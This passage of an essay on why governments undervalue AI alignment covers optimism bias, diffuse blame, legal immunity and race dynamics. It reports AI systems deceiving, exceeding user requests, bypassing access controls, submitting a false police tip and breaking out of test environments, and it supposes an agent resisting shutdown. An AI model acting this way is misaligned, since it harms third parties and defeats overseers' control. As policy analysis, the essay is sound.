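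Honest error can't easily explain this, because most of the mistakes were in the same direction and Flyvbjerg found that accuracy hadn't improved in 70 years. Road traffic forecasts did look like honest error, since about as many were too high as too low.

Flyvbjerg also rejected optimism bias as the main cause, because he doubted that a whole profession could fool itself for 70 years. He found better evidence for misrepresentation in interviews. A British planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that high costs make national funding less likely. An American planner told the researcher Martin Wachs that she had estimated two to three thousand daily passengers for a streetcar extension. An elected county official told her to raise the estimate to twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought the project needed to win a federal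 grant. When she refused, he asked her boss to take her off the project.

The interviews are more convincing than the argument about learning, because forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if somebody compares forecasts with results. Flyvbjerg himself later told British MPs that governments and businesses very rarely check whether a project delivered the promised benefits (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Governments Management of Major Projects*, 2018). Without those checks, planners could remain sincerely optimistic throughout their careers.

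Two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked this work in 2018. They called the choice between delusion and deception a false one, and attributed most overruns to changes in project scope and the difficulty of complex construction. They also argued that Flyvbjerg's sample was unrepresentative, and that he made overruns look bigger by measuring from the decision to build instead of from when the government later signs a contract.

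Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that they had never presented delusion and deception as an either/or choice, and that some of them had called the two "complementary" in 2009. They agreed that changes of plan raise costs, but argued that planners know such changes are common and still allow too little for them. They measured overruns from the decision to build because they wanted to know whether governments had good information at that point. They also pointed out that in one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget even when measured from the contract.

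The dispute continued the next year, when Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that flawed methods had produced the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take and how much they will cost.

Most large projects go over budget, even by Love's own figures, but the cause is less certain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat the fact that estimates are usually too low as proof of bias, but a government can produce this pattern just by choosing the projects that look cheapest. Suppose ten projects would each cost £100 million, and honest but imprecise estimates range from £80 million to £120 million. A ministry that funds the three with the lowest estimates will get three overruns, even though no estimator was biased. The interviews show that some planners misrepresent costs, but not how much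 of the average overrun this causes.

Cost overruns are only indirect evidence about rare disasters. Every underestimated cost eventually appears in a bill, but an official who ignores a 1% risk will face no consequences 99 times in 100. A sponsor has similar reasons for making a project look safe and making it look cheap, but its errors about safety could be much larger than its errors about cost because it gets so little feedback on them. Nobody has records of enough rare disasters to test this properly.

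The size of an agency's error can determine whether it funds protection against an AI catastrophe. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe over a decade is 1%. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth $646 billion to the United States. The average transport project in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data cost 28% more than its estimate. An agency that understated the risk of AI to the same degree would value the protection at about $505 billion and make nearly the same decisions. If it understated the risk a thousandfold, which is the gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers, it would value the protection at only $646 million and turn down a $10 billion programme.

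### Who judges national AI projects?

Governments have mostly placed their AI testers inside departments that also promote AI. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, and its nearest Chinese equivalent in testing works under the industry ministry. These testers don't build the models, so they have less reason to mislead than NASA's managers did. But they answer to ministers who want the industry to succeed, as Japan's nuclear regulator did.

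In military projects, the same department usually sets the requirement, pays for the system and decides whether it is ready. In September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. A November 30 memo schedules the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

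The memo also sets deadlines over the next few weeks for planning careers in robotics, consulting Congress about new powers and nominating a commander. None of the milestones in Vincent's account is a safety test. The two officials running the project report directly to Hegseth. Their memo says he can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

No one would expect a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters to include a testing plan. Pentagon rules issued in 2023 require senior officials to review autonomous weapons before they are developed and fielded. Most failures of a cheap drone would also do far less harm than the failures that worry AI researchers. But the reviewers work for the same department as the project, and the department has announced a starting date before anyone can know how long proper testing will take. This creates pressure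 similar to what NASA's engineers faced.

Flyvbjerg said in evidence to MPs that IT projects perform worst of all the major types he studies, partly because the field is young and partly because people can't picture what they are building. The technology also changes every two or three years, so a long project may be out of date before it is finished. These problems apply at least as strongly to AI, which is another reason to distrust early estimates for it. Planners can correct optimistic forecasts using records of similar past projects, but no such records exist for AI systems powerful enough to escape control.

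Officials could also repeat the O-ring mistake by concluding that escapes are harmless after an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and does little damage. The environment was supposed to hold the agent, so the escape is a design failure, and the small amount of damage is weak evidence of what the next escape will do. An agency that began counting only harmful escapes as failures would be repeating what NASA did when it stopped counting cracked blades as failures.

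### OpenAI shelves its own model

A sponsor can also judge its own project harshly. OpenAI planned to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in its chatbot and coding tool in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had also gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them.

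Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on the previous model, especially in working without human help, and that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". Despite this commercial pressure, its researchers reported bad results and its managers acted on them.

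OpenAI had also tightened its standards after an earlier failure, whereas NASA had loosened its own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of advanced models for two weeks. It says it held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them.

The case shows that sponsors don't always hide or overlook danger, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. The model's faults appeared during ordinary testing, so nobody had to estimate the probability of something they had never seen. A model that behaved well until it was too late to stop might have passed the same tests. The attack on Hugging Face only two months earlier had also given OpenAI unusual reasons for caution. Finally, outsiders are more likely to hear about a model that a company cancels than about a standard it quietly relaxes.

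OpenAI could also replace the model quickly. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the cancellation delayed its next major model by only weeks. An agency that has spent years on a single system and promised it to a president by a certain date would find it much harder to cancel.

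## Who is held responsible when an AI system fails?

People who approve a risky project have more reason to examine it closely if they expect to be held responsible for its failure. Fear of blame could therefore offset some of the optimism of agencies that sponsor AI. But many people help build, test and use a national AI system, so each of them can expect to escape most of the blame. Even someone who took all the blame would lose very little compared with what the country would lose.

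### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility.

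Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people whose decisions caused the harm. Blaming the whole organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

Individuals have fewer excuses than they might think. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Nearly everyone involved in an oil spill can deny causing the whole disaster, but somebody decided to skip a normal precaution when drilling the well. A competent executive knows that drilling crews sometimes ignore procedures, even without foreseeing each mistake. Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit, because the harm is far greater than all the shares of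 blame that investigators assign to individuals.

Suppose a defence ministry buys an AI agent to manage its supplies, and the agent shuts down a port while resisting an attempt to switch it off. The developer trained the model, but the ministry connected it to systems that the developer had never seen. The evaluator tested it for a few weeks and had no power to stop the purchase. Ministry officials relied on those tests. The operator followed the manual and couldn't inspect the model's reasoning. The head of government had told ministries to adopt AI quickly but had never heard of this agent. All five could truthfully offer these facts in their defence. Thompson says that in badly designed organisations, the people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it.

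Political scientists would call it diffuse accountability when responsibility is divided so that no one person or body expects to answer for a failure. For example, nine American bodies help govern advanced AI, but none of them clearly decides whether a model is safe to release.

An inquiry after a disaster may not assign responsibility either. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its report instead blamed general faults, most prominently a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and what else they could have done. He wants investigators to identify individual mistakes, mainly to learn from them, and governments to name people to correct the organisation's flaws.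 This would involve more people, as he admits, but their duties would be clearer.

### Passing the buck

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join whichever side is winning. They may even give up powers that could have brought them credit.

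The voluntary pact that President Trump asked AI companies to make in September fits this account, because a president who leaves safety to the companies can blame them if something goes wrong. But a sincere dislike of regulation would explain the pact equally well.

Deflecting responsibility may also be a mistake. Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* found in experiments that the public judged executives more favorably in a crisis when they accepted responsibility than when they deflected it, because accepting it improved people's view of their leadership. Weaver could still be right about what politicians do, since they may misjudge the public. But the result doesn't give leaders more reason to prevent failures, because a failure does them less political harm if they can recover much of the lost support by accepting responsibility.

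### What an official stands to lose

The penalty that an official can expect from a failure is:

expected penalty = p × b × F

Here p is the chance of the failure, b is the chance that this official is blamed if it happens, and F is what the official would lose if blamed, including salary, reputation and, very rarely, liberty. F is limited to what the official has to lose. The country's expected loss is p × L, where L is its loss if the failure happens, and L can be millions of times larger than F.

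Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 1%, b is 10% and F is $5 million. The official's expected penalty is then $5,000, and a safety programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would reduce it by $500. If the failure were a catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley consider, the same programme would be worth $1.27 trillion to the United States before discounting.

As a member of the public, the official would also gain from the programme's 0.055-point cut in each American's risk of death, which is worth $3,850 at $7 million per life. But if the programme delayed a project that the head of government wanted, and this added even one percentage point to the chance of losing that $5 million career, the official's expected loss would be $50,000, more than eleven times the combined benefit. Many officials would still support the programme because they care about other people, even though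 doing so would be against their own interests.

Even $500 is too high for a catastrophe on that scale, because the courts, legislatures and newspapers that would assign blame might not survive it. The official's penalty could therefore be smallest for the worst failures, as in this table, which also uses invented values for b and F:

| Failure | Loss to the country | Chance of blame (b) | Cost of blame (F) | Average penalty if it happens | Penalty per $1 million lost |
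|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent corrupts a ministry's records | $50 million | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| An agent disables the power grid | $100 billion | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $10 |
| An AI system escapes control and kills most of the population | $1,270 trillion | near zero | $5 million | near zero | near zero |

A head of government has more to lose than an ordinary official and is harder to overlook when people assign blame. Voters can remove leaders, but they don't reliably punish them for disasters.

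The EU's AI Act also caps fines on companies, at 3% of turnover for a company with a turnover above €500 million and at €15 million for a smaller one. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is less than 1% of the $100 billion in damage that marks the threshold for a catastrophe on Saeri and colleagues' scale. Only a company with a turnover of more than $3.3 trillion could be fined $100 billion.

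The comparison makes the fine look weaker than it is, because the Commission can impose it for breaking the rules even if nobody is harmed. If the company takes an illegal shortcut that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost to society is $100 million. If the Commission has an even chance of catching the violation and imposes the full fine, the company can expect to lose €300 million, which should be enough to deter it. If the shortcut instead added the same risk of a catastrophe that killed most of the population, the expected cost to a country the size of the United States would be over a trillion dollars, thousands of times the expected fine.

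The AI Act's fines also have little effect on governments' own projects. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a minister who buys a company's product doesn't pay the company's fines.

### Blame for a false alarm

Officials can also get the blame for being too careful. If a minister delays a model six months for testing and a rival country takes the lead, everyone can see that and find out who ordered the delay. The minister can't prove that the tests prevented a disaster, even if they did.

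American health officials took a risk of this kind in 1976. Early that year, a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

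The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis and sometimes death, for every 100,000 people who received it. Officials stopped the programme in December, and the new administration removed Sencer early the next year.

The decision to prepare was more defensible than its result suggests. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, equivalent to roughly 1.4 million in the 1976 population. If the new virus had only a 1% chance of causing a pandemic a tenth as deadly, the expected toll would still be about 1,400 deaths, compared with around 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, most of them not fatal. However, a vaccine would not have prevented all those deaths, and Sencer had no reliable estimate of the probability of a pandemic.

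Some of the criticism did not depend on hindsight. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the new health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They accepted that the government had reason to make a vaccine, but faulted officials for deciding at the same time to inject it, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. They also faulted officials for not planning how they would reconsider if the virus didn't spread.

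Their account also complicates the idea that fear of blame discourages prevention, because here it pushed President Ford towards action. Sencer made his recommendation in writing, in an election year. If Ford had refused and people had started dying, the memo would have done him severe political damage once it became public.

Warnings about AI rarely put a leader in that position. Sencer named a disease, a remedy and a deadline, and the flu season would soon show whether he was right. A warning that AI might escape control within twenty years gives a president no such deadline, and no single measure would clearly have prevented the disaster. A written warning about a particular model, sent just before its release, would be much harder to ignore.

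### What American law expects of agencies

In the United States, people harmed by a government AI system would often have nobody to sue. In 1947, fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded in the harbour at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the victims could not sue the government, because the law that allows negligence claims against it makes an exception for policy judgements. Congress later voted to compensate them. Since 1988, federal employees have been personally immune from most negligence claims over their work. That same year, the Court decided in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that military contractors are generally not liable for a design if they followed the government's precise specifications and warned it of the dangers they knew about.

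The law also makes inaction safer than action. An agency that issues a rule must defend its reasons if someone challenges it in court, but it usually doesn't have to defend a decision not to enforce the law against a particular danger. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review such decisions.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) says that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. One example is a 1983 case about nuclear waste.

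The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its power plant licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak. It admitted that water might reach the waste and carry radioactive material to the surface, but thought this improbable. An appeals court struck down the rule because it prevented that uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor.

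The regulator had used the zero only for decisions on individual plants and was studying waste disposal separately. It had also deliberately overestimated other leaks by assuming that all the radioactive gas in used fuel would escape before workers sealed the site. Finally, it was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where O'Connor thought judges should defer most to an agency's expertise.

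An agency can't use this ruling as a general excuse for ignoring the risk of AI failure. The case concerned environmental reviews, and O'Connor stressed that the regulator had studied the danger and published its doubts. An agency that never considered the risk from its AI system could not claim the same.

The regulator's reasoning is still a poor model for pricing rare disasters, because the regulator based the figure on what would probably happen. If a leak has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $10 billion, the most likely loss is zero but the expected loss is $500 million. An official who left AI failure out of every decision because it probably wouldn't happen would make the same mistake.

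Most agencies have not studied the risk at all. Phillips-Robins found no attempt to put a value on controlling misaligned AI in any public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation. He also reports that some agencies ignore any risk below an arbitrary probability. He proposed an executive order that would make agencies report to the White House every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and plans for reducing them. After a disaster, an agency that had reported the risk could no longer claim it hadn't known.

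### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody passed it to detectives.

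Police learned of the tip only on October 7, when Anthropic notified them, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted it. Police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Two days after notifying the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of misbehaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms it should not have. It bypassed access controls to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites.

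*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the known cases had minimal effect. Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. The company changed its training to make this less likely and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Earlier break-ins by Claude had done more serious damage to confidence in Anthropic's testing, and they show how many parties even a test can involve. An outside partner had built the hacking exercises. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, while CyberScoop describes a setup error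 on the partner's side. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, which is normal for such tests.

In July, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The search missed some tests that had also been online. In August, the company discovered a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. That break-in had happened in January and gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

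Slow detection lowers b, the chance that anyone gets the blame, because nobody can be punished for a failure until someone finds it. Outsiders also depended on Anthropic to search its own records and publish the results. A company that searched less carefully would have had less to disclose, so regulators who punish only disclosed failures could discourage companies from looking for them.

Anthropic accepted responsibility as a company. It wrote that, following a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers use blameless reviews because people report mistakes more readily when they won't lose their jobs for it. Thompson's complaint about the September 11 commission could apply here too, but a company can choose not to punish its staff and still name the person responsible for making sure test machines are offline.

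### What the authorities did

Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. In response, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had already begun an investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its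 models.

The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress did not create with escaped AI agents in mind. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that power, though it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Prosecutors would also struggle to use the main US law against hacking, because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A company that believed its test was offline could say it had no such intention.

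The European Commission can impose much larger fines. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Its planned formal investigations could start as soon as December, according to Reuters.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the tests from which agents escaped, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. That exemption could protect a company whose unreleased model escaped during a safety test, but it doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached other people's computers, and the companies could reply that they never meant the agent to leave the laboratory. The exemption would be harder to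 apply to the false police tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for nine months.

The companies may have another defence, because the attack on Hugging Face and all four of Claude's break-ins happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to fine the makers of these models took effect.

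## How does a race lower the value a state sees in alignment?

Optimistic agencies, short terms in office and shared blame can each make alignment look less valuable to the officials who decide whether to fund it. Together they can reduce its perceived value much further, because the errors they cause compound. A race with a rival state can make these errors worse, and it also makes officials see delay as a danger in itself.

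### Multiplying the errors

Invented numbers can illustrate how the errors combine. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its AI failed, and an alignment programme would cut the chance of failure by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1 unit. But the programme also slows the state's AI, which lowers its chance of beating its rival by two percentage points. If winning is worth 30 units, the delay removes 0.6 units of expected value. An unbiased government would fund the programme, because the net gain is 0.4 units.

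A government with the three errors would value the same programme like this:

| Error | Multiply by | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Optimism: the agency reports half the true risk | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Horizon: the leader counts only the 60% of the risk that falls before leaving office | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Shared blame: the leader expects to answer for only half of any failure | 0.5 | 0.15 |

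The state perceives a private value of 0.15 in alignment, and the loss from delay is still 0.6. That loss would have to fall by three quarters before the state chose alignment.

Nobody has measured these factors for any government's AI programme. Underestimating the risk by half is a mild error compared with that of NASA's managers, who put the danger of a shuttle flight a thousand times lower than their engineers did. The result also depends on the loss from delay. The government would adopt the programme despite all three errors if that loss were 0.1, but optimism alone would be enough to stop it if the loss were 0.6.

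Multiplying the factors may count some errors twice. A leader who leaves office before a failure also escapes most of the blame for it. If the leader expects to answer for half of all failures, including those that happen after leaving office, that half already includes the effect of the short horizon, and the perceived value is 0.25 instead of 0.15. Optimism and shared blame overlap too, since an official who doesn't expect to be punished has little reason to check an agency's reassuring estimate. If all three were the same error, the value would fall only to 0.5. The state would still refuse to pay for alignment, but a much smaller cut in the cost would change its decision.

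Dread could raise the perceived value instead. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the programme removes all of it, and officials read an optimistic estimate of 0.5%. The prospect theory formula for losses implies that they would react as if the risk were about 2.5%. After the discounts for horizon and blame, the programme would seem worth 0.75, and the state would buy it. But if the programme cut the true risk from 4% to 3%, and officials read estimates of half those figures, the perceived value would be only about 0.32. Alignment work is more likely to reduce the risk than to remove it, so dread may not help much.

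### Does the prize shrink as well?

A leader who ignores losses after the next election should also ignore gains after it. If the leader counts only 60% of the gains from winning the race and expects half the credit, the perceived loss from delay falls from 0.6 to 0.18. The alignment programme seems to be worth 0.15, so the state would still reject it, but the perceived loss would have to fall by only another sixth to match that value. Without the optimism about risk, the programme would seem to be worth 0.30, and the state would adopt it. Short horizons and shared blame therefore discourage alignment only if they reduce the expected losses from AI failure more than the expected gains from winning.

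National decision-makers probably underweight low-probability AI failure because the gains from AI may come sooner than the losses. Leaders can also take personal credit for a success and spread the blame for a failure across several agencies. But some of the largest benefits of leading in AI might take decades to arrive, and a leader focused on the short term would ignore those too.

A state that is sure of its lead in the AI race would worry less about delaying for safety, since it would expect to lose a few months and still be ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead of everyone and will stay there.

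The value of winning is also a matter of judgement. Roussel and colleagues represent it as a variable from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). It depends partly on how hostile the two states are and how quickly the winner could turn its lead into military power. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

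In the illustration, officials who thought defeat was as bad as AI failure would value winning at 100 units instead of 30. The two-point drop in the chance of winning would then reduce expected value by 2 units, and the state would choose not to pursue alignment even if it judged the risk perfectly. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad defeat would actually be.

### What a rival adds

People tend to overweight threats that are vivid, recent and intentional, so officials may give a rival state too much weight and AI failure too little. A rival has a name, leaders and armed forces, while an AI system that might escape control in ten years is hard to picture. The evidence for this bias is indirect, since it comes from studies of terrorism and natural disasters. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials react more strongly to a rival than to an AI accident with the same expected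 harm. The American public doesn't fit the pattern, since far more people in the AP-NORC poll gave high importance to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China.

Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying of American officials about an AI race with China comes from technology companies. They compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they would gain from a competitive policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, though they base this partly on what Chinese leaders say and do in public. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were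 in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200.

Rivalry can also make a warning look disloyal. When Trump called the fear of AI a hoax in September 2026, he added that only China was happy about it. An official who read that might hesitate to report a safety problem. But one leader's remark doesn't show that anyone kept quiet. And in China, Zheng Nanning publicly warned about loss of control just three months after briefing the Politburo.

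A race may also encourage secrecy, which leaves fewer people able to challenge an agency's estimate. Rendall and colleagues make this argument but don't measure the effect, and they acknowledge that today's competition is much less secret than the nuclear arms race was. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face, and the outside evaluator METR published its own investigation. If the attack had come from a classified military project, the only report might have been one written by the agency responsible and read by a few officials.

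Each side may also trust its own safety work more than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it "benevolent preemption" when a developer races because it thinks the world would be in more danger if someone else won. Suppose American officials think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if the United States builds superintelligence first and a 15% chance if China does. They would then see speeding up as a safety measure. If Chinese officials believe the reverse, both countries speed up, and both have less time for testing.

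One government may be more careful than the other, but they can't both be, and neither can easily inspect the other's work. Some supporters of racing say they would use a lead to make time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly so that it could later use some of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes the government will still care about safety by then, and that China won't attack first.

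### Wanting to believe that the fast path is safe

A leader who has committed a country to a race has a strong reason to hope that fast development is safe. This kind of wishful thinking has some experimental support. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues ran four experiments in which 1,114 people had to identify patterns, such as whether a screen showed more red or blue dots. One of the two possible answers, if correct, meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within seconds. Participants' answers didn't affect this risk, and they could earn a bonus for being right.

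They identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns correctly but only 69.8% of the feared ones. The gap appeared in all four experiments and ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Engelmann and colleagues describe the bias with a simple model in which people trade the comfort of a hopeful belief against its costs:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is the amount of wishful thinking. The numerator measures the dread that a hopeful belief relieves, where σ is how much the person suffers from anxiety about the future, q is the chance of harm if the news is bad, and Z is how much the harm would hurt. M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer.

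The experiments supported only part of this. People deceived themselves more when a pattern was hard to read, as the model predicts. But a larger possible loss made them more anxious without clearly increasing the bias. In three of the experiments, a much larger bonus for accuracy (up to 200 times as large) didn't reduce the bias. Bigger bonuses reduced it only in the dot experiment, where people could take their time and count, and only among those who made more effort and became more accurate.

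This suggests that high stakes don't protect a leader from wishful thinking if more study can't settle the question. Officials can test whether a model makes errors in a database, but it's harder to determine whether a model would resist shutdown once it was strong enough to succeed, because a dangerous model might behave well in every test.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. People were again wishful when they might lose money, but slightly pessimistic when they might win it. If the same holds in a race, fear would lower a leader's estimate of the danger from AI without raising the estimate of what victory would bring. But defeat by a rival is also a frightening loss, so the same bias should make leaders underestimate the rival too. The experiments can't show which fear a leader would suppress.

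Hoping for good news may not be enough to distort beliefs. In surveys for *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), most people expected others to distort the facts in favour of their political party or their own performance. They didn't expect a general bias towards good news, even though they thought good news would make people happier. If the respondents are right, a race could distort beliefs about safety by turning a technical question into one about the country's performance and the leader's own record. But the surveys mostly measured people's predictions about one another, and Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking even where neither political loyalty nor pride was involved.

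The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) presents a theory of how denial spreads among people working on a joint project. When they receive bad news about the project, each can face the news or ignore it. Suppose that a person would lose 10 units if everyone continued with a bad project, and that 8 of those units depend on what the others do. If the others face the news and stop, that person can do the same and lose nothing. If the others continue, facing the news means accepting a loss of 8 that one person can't prevent. Ignoring the news is more comfortable, so one person's denial encourages another's.

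Each state in a race could suffer from the other's recklessness, just as colleagues can suffer from each other's. A government that admitted AI was dangerous while its rival raced ahead would have to live with a threat it couldn't remove alone. The theory also predicts that subordinates take their beliefs from the leaders whose decisions affect them most, so an agency might become more optimistic after a president promises to win the race.

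Bénabou had no data on races, and wrote that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. His best field evidence comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than lawyers or analysts in other fields to buy a home at the peak, and slower to sell when prices started to fall. They were risking their own money, so their optimism looks sincere. Some of the laboratory evidence he cites has held up less well. Engelmann and colleagues report that another team repeated one of those experiments, on price predictions, and found pessimism.

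### The winner's curse

Even if no state were biased, a race could still let the state that most underestimated the danger of an AI system decide whether to deploy it. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse. When bidders for an oil field each estimate how much oil it holds, the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated it most. Shulman and Thornley argue that, similarly, the AI developers who most underestimate the danger of deploying a system are the most likely to deploy it.

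*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that the same thing can happen to people who care only about the common good. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have released rabbits, and it took only one who thought they would do little harm.

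If each of N states has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful deployment to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose deployment would do 1 unit of harm, and each state's estimate of that harm has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each state then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With five states, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

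The curse gets worse if the states also share an optimism bias. The last column of this table assumes that every state's estimate is too favourable by half a standard deviation:

| Number of states that could deploy | Chance that at least one does, no bias | Chance with shared optimism |
|---|---|---|
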